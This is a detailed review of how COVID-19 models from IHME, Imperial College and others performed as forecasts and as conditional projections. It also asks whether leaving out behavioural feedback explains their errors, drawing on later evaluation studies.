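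Forecasts and conditional projections help with different decisions. A hospital administrator buying ventilators needs a forecast of how many patients will arrive. A forecast is of little use to a governor deciding whether to close businesses, because the forecaster had to guess what the governor would do. The governor needs at least two conditional projections, one with the closures and one without.

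Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led Imperial's COVID-19 team, made a similar distinction in his evidence to the UK's pandemic inquiry. He wrote in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that forecasters usually look only a few weeks ahead, because behaviour and policy change, and that scenarios covering many months need a model that represents transmission. By that standard, IHME's curve fit was unsuitable for either forecasts or scenarios beyond the first few weeks. Four months was too long for a forecast, and the model could project only one policy, as Schroeder concedes, because IHME had fitted it to places that had locked down. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025), American guidance for health departments, starts from the same distinction.

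### Schroeder's defence of IHME

Schroeder, a philosopher, argues that critics judged IHME's early April model as a forecast when it was a conditional projection. IHME headed its web page "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Its researchers explained many of their inputs in great detail but never argued that every state would adopt strict measures, which they would have needed to do for a forecast but not to explore a scenario.

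If this reading is right, the 107,000 deaths that Schroeder counts by the end of May (the CDC's figure was 104,379) do not refute the projection of 60,000, because the country did not meet the condition it depended on. He thinks 60,000 was a reasonable figure for a strict lockdown, since Germany, with about a quarter of America's population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave. He adds that if the projection was accurate, failing to enact the measures led to about 47,000 more deaths by the end of May. Americans also mistook the model's best case for the number of deaths to expect.

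IHME's own language suggests that it was making a forecast. It used the word "forecasting" in its documentation and offered to help hospitals prepare for a surge, which calls for a forecast. Murray answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast," and was surprised that most states had not imposed the measures. Schroeder reports all of this but doubts that a major research centre could have been naive enough to expect every state to lock down. Murray's surprise suggests that he did expect it, as does Gakidou's explanation in May that IHME had wrongly assumed distancing would last. Schroeder discloses that he was once a visiting fellow at IHME and has published with Murray.

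The label matters less than it seems, because the projection would have been too low even if its policy assumptions had held. Schroeder used the version of 8 April, which assumed that states would adopt any missing measures within seven days. With about 19 days between infection and death, as in the earlier SEIR examples, orders issued on 15 April could have prevented few deaths before 4 May, when the CDC's count passed 68,000. Even a perfect lockdown would have left the total above 60,000, and many people who were already infected were still to die.

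The same arithmetic limits how many deaths additional lockdowns could have prevented. About 36,000 people died between 4 May and 31 May, so new orders in mid-April could not have saved 47,000 lives by the end of May.

New York tests the model more directly because its closures counted as full distancing under IHME's weights. Even there, IHME's forecasts of intensive care beds were too low from the third week of April, and about a quarter of the daily death counts fell outside its April intervals.

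Schroeder is still right that the gap between 60,000 and 107,000 proves little by itself. His defence is also stronger for June and July, because IHME's model gave no projection for a country that had reopened. But the forecast could still have misled a hospital that used it to plan for the summer.

### Imperial College's 2.2 million

On 16 March 2020, Imperial's team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The report used an individual-based simulation, a type of agent-based model, rather than a SEIR model. The simulation uses census data to place people in households, schools and workplaces. About a third of simulated infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. The model can therefore represent closing schools or quarantining one household,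 instead of only lowering everyone's contacts.

The team assumed a reproduction number of 2.4 and an infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, and set the start date of the simulated epidemic to match the deaths reported by 14 March. It compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic but leaves the reproduction number above 1, with suppression, which reduces that number below 1.

| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
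|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | Not given |
| Suppression with schools and universities also closed | 8,700 to 39,000 | Not given |

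The suppression figures cover two years. In those runs, general distancing and school closures began when weekly intensive care cases passed a threshold and stopped when cases fell to a quarter of that threshold. The ranges come from trying different thresholds. With all the measures in use, distancing was in force 71% to 78% of the time.

Imperial's team, unlike IHME's, gave officials several policies to compare. It said people were unlikely to carry on without changing their behaviour. But it wrote that it "would predict" 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if they did and governments took no action, and some readers treated these numbers as forecasts. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes them as forecasts and discusses them under the heading of "incredible certitude". Ferguson told the inquiry that modellers routinely include a run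 without interventions because it is the only way to measure the benefit of acting.

The report's projection of 2.2 million deaths can't be checked against the record, because no country carried on as normal, but its inputs can be. Ferguson put the UK's infection fatality ratio in the first wave at about 1%, close to the assumed 0.9%. The reproduction number was too low, because the report tried only values from 2 to 2.6 and his team later estimated 2.8 to 3 for March.

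An error in the reproduction number matters far more in some scenarios than in others. Without any measures, raising the number from 2 to 2.6 increases British deaths by a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, because most people catch the virus either way. With isolation, quarantine and general distancing, deaths more than double, from 47,000 to 110,000 at the lowest threshold. The projection without measures, which drew the most criticism, was therefore the least sensitive to this error. It depended much more on the assumption that people would not react to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

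The suppression scenarios are closer to what Britain did, and their errors are easier to see. The team had underestimated how far the epidemic had already spread. By 22 March, weekly intensive care admissions had passed 400, the highest threshold in the report, so Britain acted later than any of the suppression runs assumed. Those runs projected too few deaths in the first wave, according to Ferguson. They also projected too many occupied intensive care beds, partly because patients stayed there for less than the assumed ten days and many people died at home or in care homes.

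### Rerunning the simulation

Physicists at the University of Edinburgh reran the simulation with measures closer to those Britain had adopted (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*). They used CovidSim, a public version of Imperial's program, to simulate case isolation, household quarantine, school closures and social distancing for everyone, from late March for 91 days. They set the start of the epidemic so that the simulation produced about 15,600 deaths by 9 April.

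The model matched reported deaths best with reproduction numbers between 3 and 3.5. Rice and colleagues concluded that it would have forecast well with a value of about 3.5, and that the lack of this value in early March was not a failure of the model.

This is evidence that the simulation could reproduce the first wave, which is easier than forecasting it. The researchers chose the reproduction number and the starting point after seeing the deaths, and they acknowledge that changing other parameters could also have fitted the data. Their best fit had about 10% of the population infected, while antibody surveys at the time suggested about 5%. The rerun also didn't match British policy exactly, because Imperial's report had not modelled the full lockdown announced on 23 March and the real measures lasted longer than 91 days.

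Wouter Edeling and colleagues studied how much the program's results depended on its 940 inputs. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), half of the variation came from three inputs: the latent period, the delay before infected people isolate themselves, and the effectiveness of distancing. The last two depend on how people behave. Even when a conditional projection specifies a policy such as "distancing for everyone", much of the result therefore still depends on the modeller's guess about how well people will follow it.

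Edeling's group also found that the simulation matched the observed data poorly, even after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. The Edinburgh researchers found a closer match, but they had adjusted their inputs to fit the deaths. Together, the studies suggest that the program could reproduce the epidemic once the right inputs were known, but that plausible inputs chosen in advance could produce large errors.

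Rice and colleagues also examined a strange result in Imperial's report, that closing schools could increase deaths. The manuscript version, *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (2020), has these figures for the UK when measures begin after 100 intensive care cases:

| Measures | Deaths in the first wave | Deaths in all waves | Peak intensive care beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing of the over-70s | 177,000 | 262,000 | 62,000 |
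| The same, with schools closed | 75,000 | 357,000 | 51,000 |

In the model, closing schools more than halves deaths while the measures last. It also leaves more people susceptible when the measures end, and the virus then spreads among the young and reaches older people once their protection is lifted. The result assumes that most measures end after three months and that no vaccine arrives. Britain kept restrictions for longer and began vaccinating in December 2020, so the table is not evidence that closing schools increased deaths.

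A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, worried that people would take the finding out of context and apply it to universities, where the virus was then spreading. The worry was reasonable. The finding was weaker for universities than the paper's wording implied, because the settings file behind this comparison closed schools but not universities, as Rice and colleagues noted.

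### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an epidemic will kill 20,000 people if a governor does nothing and 5,000 if the governor closes businesses. The governor will close them only if the forecast is above 10,000 deaths. If the forecast is 20,000, the governor closes businesses and 5,000 people die. If the forecast is 5,000, businesses stay open and 20,000 people die. No single number can be right, however good the model, but two conditional projections, 20,000 deaths without closures and 5,000 with them, would both be correct.

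A forecaster can avoid the problem of failed policy assumptions only by predicting the policy response as well as the disease, as IHME tried to do with its threshold rule for the winter. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well the forecaster predicts governors' decisions.

Imperial's projections changed policy. *UK starts social distancing after new model points to 260 000 potential deaths* (Mahase, 2020), published in the BMJ, reported that the modelling had forced the British government to change its plan. The government dropped a plan close to the Imperial report's best mitigation scenario and asked everyone to avoid contact with others. The projections also influenced the White House, according to The Independent's *Chilling scientific paper upends Trump and Johnson's responses*.

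The published report probably deserves less credit than those accounts give it. Ferguson says the British government had in effect made its decision the day before publication, after officials had seen similar results from his team. Other evidence also supported the decision. On 13 March he asked health service representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans, and they said no. The first hospital surveillance data also showed that the epidemic was further along than his team had thought.

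A low forecast can have the opposite effect. Schroeder points out that the White House cited IHME's model while recommending a short extension of distancing, far less than the model assumed. If this reassurance made officials readier to reopen, it helped push the outcome above the forecast, although that effect would be very hard to measure.

Modellers can also claim too much for a projection that did not come true. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* subtracted observed deaths from the deaths its model projected without interventions and attributed the difference to government measures. This credits governments with deaths that people would have prevented anyway by protecting themselves. Imperial had said in its March report that such voluntary changes in behaviour were highly likely.

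### Scoring only the weeks when the assumptions held

One simple check is whether the outcome fell within the range of a group's scenarios. *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios* (2021) applied this check to three European countries in late 2020, and demand for beds fell well within the range in all three. But the range included a scenario with no measures, which no country followed, so it was wide enough to contain almost any outcome.

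The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offered a better test. Modellers set it up in December 2020 as a longer-range counterpart to the Forecast Hub. It published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four scenarios covering the next 12 to 52 weeks. In most rounds, the scenarios combined high and low values of two uncertain factors, such as how many people would accept vaccination and how easily a new variant would spread.

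Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. They scored the projections in four steps:

1. They compared the assumptions with later data. Of the 28 pairs of high and low values, they could check 19, and in 14 of those the real value fell between the two for most of the period.
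2. They discarded the weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This removed 79 of 400 weeks.
3. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 292 weeks.
4. They scored the projections for those weeks with the weighted interval score and coverage, as they would have scored forecasts.

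In the rounds that unanticipated variants affected, those variants took over after 22 weeks on average, so even careful scenarios went out of date within about five months. That is only slightly longer than the horizon of IHME's first release.

The Scenario Hub also combined its models differently from the Forecast Hub. It averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each outcome, after dropping the most extreme ones. If half the models expect about 1,000 deaths and half expect about 5,000, this method keeps both possibilities and gives a wide interval, while the Forecast Hub's median removes much of the disagreement.

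| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's score relative to a "no change" baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble easily beat the baseline, though a forecast of "no change" is easy to beat over many months. It did worse than the Forecast Hub's forecasts made four weeks before each date, with twice the error for deaths. But for most of the weeks those forecasters had much more recent data, often by months, so an error only twice theirs is a respectable result.

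The ensemble was poor at predicting turning points. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat in 43% of cases, against 33% for random guessing, and it predicted only 24% of the increases. It missed the size and timing of the 2021 Delta wave, even though most estimates of how easily Delta spread fell within the assumed range. It did much better on the first Omicron wave, when modellers had early data from South Africa and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

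Howerton and colleagues also checked their selection of scenarios. If the models were good and the chosen scenarios were the closest to reality, those scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with assumptions judged less realistic gave a more accurate projection.

Four early rounds included assumptions about distancing and other restrictions, but the researchers could not tell which assumptions had held because they found no data detailed enough to show how well people had complied. This limits the method's use for spring 2020, when restrictions and compliance were the main things modellers had to guess. Choosing the best scenario afterwards also favours the projections over ordinary forecasts, because forecasters get only one guess.

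Part of this approach still works for IHME's first model. A state's failure to lock down as assumed cannot excuse errors in the first two or three weeks of a forecast, when most deaths come from existing infections. The low forecasts from mid-April and the missed next-day counts were therefore failures of the model. But a forecast for July in a state that reopened in May should not count as a test of the conditional projection.

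Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with corrected assumptions might be a better test of the models themselves. The Edinburgh physicists had done much the same for Britain, but with a recreated program, because Imperial had not released the original code behind its March report.

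## Whether missing behavioural responses explain the errors

Imperial's April 2020 forecasts were many times too high, while IHME's curve fit was too low from the middle of that month. Behavioural feedback could explain both errors. As deaths rise, people stay at home and governors close businesses, and as deaths fall, people go out again and governors lift their orders. A SEIR model with fixed transmission forecasts too many deaths during a surge because it leaves out the coming drop in contacts, while a curve that assumes lasting restrictions forecasts too few after the peak because it leaves out the rise that follows.

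Friedman and colleagues offered part of this explanation when they wrote that real epidemics seldom kept growing exponentially, probably because people and governments reacted. They did not test the idea, which would require comparing versions of one model with and without the reaction.

### A SEIR model that responds to deaths

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, built such a pair. Their model, SEIRb, has the usual four groups and a transmission rate that depends on recent deaths (the b stands for behaviour):

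β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf′)^γ

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, w is the effect of the weather, and f′ is the death rate as people perceive it. The parameters α and γ set how strongly people react. Perception trails reality, so f′ moves towards the actual death rate f over time:

df′/dt = (f − f′)/τ

The delay τ has one value when deaths are above the perceived level and another when they are below it, because people may become frightened faster than they relax.

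Suppose a state of 10 million people has a reproduction number of 2.5 at normal levels of contact, weather has no effect, γ is 1 and α is 0.03 for each daily death. The reproduction number is then 2.5 / (1 + 0.03 × daily deaths), which equals 1 at 50 deaths a day. For simplicity, assume each round of infection takes 8 days, deaths follow infections by one round, and people react to deaths immediately.

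| Day | Deaths per day | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 70 | 0.80 |
| 48 | 60 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 43 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 48 | 1.02 |
| 96 | 53 | 0.97 |
| 112 | 50 | 1.00 |

Deaths overshoot 50, fall below it and then settle. Only about 5% of the state's population has caught the virus by the end, so immunity explains little of this pattern.

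Both errors described in the hypothesis appear in this example. A forecaster who holds the reproduction number at its day-16 value of 1.5 projects about 320 deaths a day for day 64, when the true figure is 43. A forecaster who assumes on day 48 that contacts will stay as low as they are projects 27 deaths a day for day 96, about half the true figure.

The same feedback can produce a plateau or a series of waves, depending on the delay between infections and deaths. If deaths followed infections by two rounds, which is closer to the 19 days in the earlier examples, daily deaths would peak near 150, fall to 13 and climb again to almost 120.

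Rahmandad and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the "same as last week" baseline was so hard to beat. If the feedback keeps bringing the reproduction number back towards 1, deaths a few weeks from now will often be close to deaths today. Youyang Gu had built something similar into his model by hand. According to the supplement to the SEIRb study, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, he added another reproduction number of about 1, which each region reached some time after reopening.

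### What the accurate models had in common

Before they built SEIRb, Rahmandad and colleagues looked for features that accurate models shared. They collected 490,210 forecasts that teams had submitted to the US Forecast Hub between 13 April 2020 and 29 March 2021. The forecasts came from 61 models and predicted weekly deaths 1 to 20 weeks ahead. Two of the researchers separately read each team's published documentation, which was sometimes only a few lines long, and sorted the models into types. They agreed 90% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

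They also recorded whether a SEIR-type model reset its groups before forecasting. A simulation that has run since February drifts from the real epidemic, so some modellers replaced its numbers of exposed and infectious people with ones that fitted the latest deaths and cases. The Kalman filter in Columbia's model does this continuously.

The researchers then compared each type's errors with those of a baseline that assumed no change in deaths, for the same places and dates. They worked with the logarithm of the error per resident, and the table converts their results to percentages. A negative percentage means a smaller error than the baseline's.

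| Type of model | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR-type, with resetting | +6% | −16% | −22% | −12% |
| SEIR-type, without resetting | +25% | 0% | −2% | −1% |
| Statistical | +15% | 0% | +3% | +9% |
| Ensembles (excluding the Hub's own) | +13% | −4% | – | – |

SEIR-type models with resetting did best at every horizon. Without resetting, they were worse than statistical models for the first few weeks and slightly better from about the fifth week. This modestly supports the view that simulating transmission helps at long range. But model type accounted for at most 2% of the variation in errors left after accounting for place and date. Only about 9% of the modelling groups used resetting, so its advantage may come from a few skilled teams. Chharia and colleagues, who scored forecasts of cases rather than deaths, found no type that was consistently better.

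The regression did not test behavioural feedback, because almost no model included it. Most SEIR-type modellers held their latest estimate of the reproduction number constant. The researchers based their hypothesis about behaviour on the documentation of the three models that did best at long range, which included Gu's and IHME's. IHME's hybrid was the only model they found in which deaths affected later transmission, because it assumed that orders would be reimposed once deaths passed a threshold. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* also found only one death-forecasting model that assumed policy would respond to the epidemic.

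Rahmandad and colleagues call IHME's entry "IHME-CurveFit", the label used in the Hub's files. Nearly all the forecasts under that label came from the hybrid model, so the entry's high ranking is not evidence that the bell-curve model forecast well.

### How well SEIRb forecast

The researchers fitted SEIRb to deaths and cases in 53 states and territories on 46 successive weekly dates, starting in May 2020, and forecast the next 20 weeks each time. They did the same with three versions that each lacked one feature, and scored every version on 46,116 forecasts.

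Removing the behavioural response worsened the forecasts most. Without it, the model did worse than the median of all the models, and worse than most individual models. Resetting helped only for about the first eight weeks, while the weather effect helped more at longer horizons. The full model ranked in the top ten at short horizons and second from about six weeks onwards, although it had only four groups and used no data on mobility, testing or hospitals. It still beat the no-change baseline 20 weeks ahead, but its lead over the baseline stopped growing after 12 weeks.

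This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the versions differ in only one respect. Three things weaken it.

In the version without behaviour, the transmission rate changed only with the weather, so the model could explain the end of the spring wave only through immunity or warmer days. The Columbia, Gu and IHME models all let past transmission vary and had trouble only with predicting future transmission. The comparison therefore overstates how much behavioural feedback would have improved them.

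Rahmandad and colleagues also designed SEIRb after seeing the epidemic, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have helped. According to the supplement, they took their weather data from a source available in May 2020 but strengthened the weather effect to match a later study. When they fitted the model for one date, they also used the best fit for the following week, which already reflected later deaths, as one of the starting points for the search.

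The third weakness is that the researchers found no strong support for the idea that behavioural models are distinctly better at turning points. If models failed because they missed people's reactions, a model with feedback should have its biggest advantage when deaths are about to change direction. But when the researchers separated forecasts that spanned a peak or trough from those that did not, IHME's hybrid and SEIRb led at long horizons in both groups. SEIRb may have done well mainly because its forecasts returned to a plateau, which is a good guess on average.

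### Surges in Austin

Sudhakar and colleagues checked whether errors depended on the direction of the epidemic. They collected the University of Texas team's forecasts for the Austin area, issued on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022, and split them according to whether the quantity being forecast had been rising or falling over the previous two weeks. These are the average errors, where a positive number means the forecast was too high:

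| Quantity | 1 day ahead, falling | 1 day ahead, rising | 20 days ahead, falling | 20 days ahead, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | +20 | +29 | +43 | +169 |
| Intensive care patients | +12 | +17 | +15 | +74 |
| Daily deaths | +1.0 | +2.8 | +1.7 | +4.0 |

The forecasts were too high on average in every case, and at 20 days the hospital and intensive care errors were four to five times larger during surges. Behavioural feedback would produce this pattern. The Texas team estimated transmission from phone data, and a model that carries a surge's transmission rate forward will miss when people become more careful.

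But part of the error must have another cause. The forecasts were already about 20 patients too high one day ahead, before people had time to change their behaviour. The errors are also measured in numbers of patients, so a model that was always 10% too high would have larger errors when hospitals were fuller. The period also covers the vaccination campaign and the Delta and Omicron variants, so these errors are weak evidence about 2020.

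The Forecast Hub's models, by contrast, typically forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising. Both findings can be true if models miss the start of a wave because they assume little change, then overshoot its peak because they extrapolate the growth. Sudhakar and colleagues did not separate early surges from late ones, so their results don't show whether this happened.

They blame the assumptions of SEIR models, above all that everyone mixes equally, and extend their conclusion to every model built on such equations. One team's forecasts for one metropolitan area can't support that, especially when SEIR models were among the best on the Hub. They do cite useful evidence about behaviour from Lemoine, a critic of an Imperial College analysis that credited lockdowns with most of the fall in European transmission. Lemoine reran the analysis and found a special effect for Sweden almost as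 large as that of a full lockdown. Sweden had no full lockdown, so people there may have cut their contacts by a similar amount without one. The unexplained Swedish effect could have other causes too, but a forecaster who changed transmission only when governments issued orders would probably have missed much of the decline.

### Poor data and the winter

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, list a dozen reasons for the failures, but people's reactions to rising deaths are not among them. The first reason is poor data. They argue that early estimates of the fatality rate and the reproduction number were too high, and that modelling groups disagreed even about how many people had died on a given day.

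Poor data clearly explain some errors, such as those in IHME's first hospital forecasts, but they are a less convincing explanation for errors that continued after the data improved. Forecasts of weekly deaths were no better in June 2020 than in April, although testing had expanded and estimates of the fatality ratio had become more reliable. Forecasters could not determine from better data on the past what people would do next.

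Seasonality is a better alternative explanation for the errors in autumn and winter. An earlier version of the comparison by Friedman and colleagues found that the models largely agreed about the summer of 2020 but diverged for the autumn and the following winter, probably because they made different assumptions about seasonality. The SEIRb experiment is consistent with this, since removing the weather effect made long forecasts worse. Behaviour mattered more, though how much more depends on that weak comparison model.

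Seasonality can't explain the spring errors. A virus that spreads less in warm weather would make April forecasts too high, which fits Imperial's but not IHME's. The effect of seasonality also can't be separated from that of behaviour with one year of data. People meet indoors more in winter, and in late 2020 many were also tired of restrictions, so a model could attribute the same rise in transmission to seasonality or to behaviour. A model that assumed strong seasonality may therefore have forecast the winter accurately even though behaviour caused the rise.

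### Whether long forecasts can work at all

Ioannidis and colleagues go further than listing causes and argue that epidemic forecasting has a poor record in general. Modellers had projected 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, and 457 people died. In 2020, forecasts of what would happen after states reopened did badly too:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 US deaths a day on 1 June (government projection, early May) | 731 |
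| 350,000 US deaths by the end of June if states reopened (Penn Wharton Budget Model) | 116,400 by 23 June |
| Over 23,000 deaths in Georgia after reopening (Massachusetts General Hospital) | 896 in the first month |
| 200,000 US deaths some time in September (Ashish Jha of Harvard, June) | About 199,000 by 21 September |

The first two were far too high, as the feedback hypothesis predicts if people remained careful after the orders ended. The other two are poor examples of failure. The passage the researchers quote about Georgia gives no timeframe for the 23,000 deaths, so the first month is not a fair test. Jha's forecast was almost exactly right. The June 2020 version of the paper counted it as a failure because daily deaths had fallen to about 600 by late June, but they rose again over the summer.

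Ioannidis and colleagues still support forecasting, despite the title of their paper. They recommend predicting full probability distributions instead of single numbers, scoring models continuously, and considering the harms of lockdowns as well as those of the virus. They also admit that one of them made failed forecasts.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make a more radical objection in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They think both the forecasters and the critics who scored them were mistaken, because forecasts should not be single numbers. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the total, so the average of past events is a poor guide to the next one.

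Their argument starts from exponential growth. If deaths multiply by e^r over some period, a modest uncertainty about r becomes a large uncertainty about deaths. If the chance that r exceeds s is e^(−s/2), the chance that deaths multiply more than x-fold is 1/√x. Deaths then have a 1 in 10 chance of growing more than a hundredfold and a 1 in 100 chance of growing more than ten-thousandfold. This distribution has no finite average, so the average of a sample will not stabilise as more data are collected.

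Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found tails of this kind in historical epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics in the data are the most famous in history, and that countless small outbreaks are missing. Leaving out small outbreaks matters less than it seems, because the method estimates the tail from the largest events, which are the most likely to be on record. It would matter more if many large epidemics outside Europe and Asia were also missing, which is quite possible.

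Behavioural feedback limits how far the growth argument applies to forecasts a few months ahead, because an error in the growth rate compounds only until people respond to the deaths. In the worked example, raising the initial reproduction number from 2.5 to 3 moves the plateau from 50 deaths a day to 67. Without feedback, the same change would triple infections over six rounds. The record is consistent with this, since SEIRb and the best Hub models still beat the baseline 20 weeks ahead, which they should not do if long forecasts contained no information. But Taleb and colleagues were mostly concerned with how bad a pandemic could become, and 20-week forecasts of American deaths provide little evidence about that.

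They also argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy if it caused people to act. This is right for a warning such as Imperial's 2.2 million deaths, but it doesn't excuse the errors in IHME's next-day forecasts, which had no time to change behaviour. The International Institute of Forecasters, which hosted the debate, noted in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) that both men thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb rejected single-number forecasts for decisions about the pandemic.

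### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most studies of behavioural feedback check only whether a model can reproduce the past. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review which found that 68% of COVID-19 models with built-in behaviour had been fitted to real data, but only 25% had had their forecasts compared with what happened.

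Studies that fit models to past data favour including behavioural responses. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, fitted four models to deaths in 30 American locations from March to July 2020. Transmission was constant in one model and fell as deaths rose in the other three. They concluded that ignoring behaviour gives wrong estimates of both how easily the virus spreads and how many people it will eventually infect. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) reports that its model fitted the waves in Miami and Montréal much worse without behavioural change. However, extra parameters usually improve a fit, so neither result shows that including behaviour would have improved forecasts.

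*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested forecasts for the first wave in nine places around the world. It compared two models that calculate people's reactions from the state of the epidemic with one that takes changes in behaviour from data. The models that calculate reactions often fitted and forecast the wave as well as the data-driven model or better, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*. This matters because forecasters have no data on future movement. But all three models included behaviour, so the study can't show how much including it improves a model.

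Hong and colleagues compared infection forecasts from a model that includes a behavioural response with those from a seasonal SEIR model that has none. In their behavioural model, a changing share of the population keeps its distance. The share grows when distancing benefits people more than normal life does, which depends on how many people are infected. They estimated the incentives from 120 days of hospital data in each of four states. The table gives the typical error, in infected people per 100,000 residents.

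| State | 60 days, with behaviour | 60 days, without | 90 days, with behaviour | 90 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 98 | 148 | 122 | 244 |
| Arizona | 51 | 116 | 156 | 267 |
| California | 39 | 75 | 112 | 163 |
| Colorado | 27 | 28 | 43 | 40 |

Adding behavioural responses to the model cut its error by 31% to 56% in three states but made no real difference in Colorado, where the researchers had assumed the strongest seasonal effect and seasonality alone produced a second wave in the model. Even with behavioural responses, the model missed the timing and height of California's second peak.

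The plain SEIR model's errors in Texas, Arizona and California do not fit the simple version of the hypothesis, which implies forecasts that are too high. The model's forecasts were too low because it predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence. A SEIR model without feedback can therefore err in either direction, depending on where in the wave the forecast begins. Hong and colleagues did not compare their model with a no-change baseline or with the Hub's forecasts, so it might be less accurate than both even if it improves on the plain model.

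Their estimates of people's incentives were unstable. Incentives fitted to 90 days of Californian data implied a single large wave, while those fitted to 120 days implied a series of shrinking waves. In tests on simulated epidemics with one wave, the model matched infections closely even though its estimates of the incentives were badly wrong. Adding behaviour to a SEIR model leads to the same identifiability problem, because it replaces a guess about future contacts with a guess about how people respond, and early data may not determine that response either.

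People's response can also change during an epidemic. In Miami, cases were the main influence on behaviour in the first wave and deaths in the second. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, found that people's sensitivity to risk varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination and signs of fatigue. SEIRb uses fixed α and γ for each forecast, so a response fitted to spring 2020 could be too strong for the winter.
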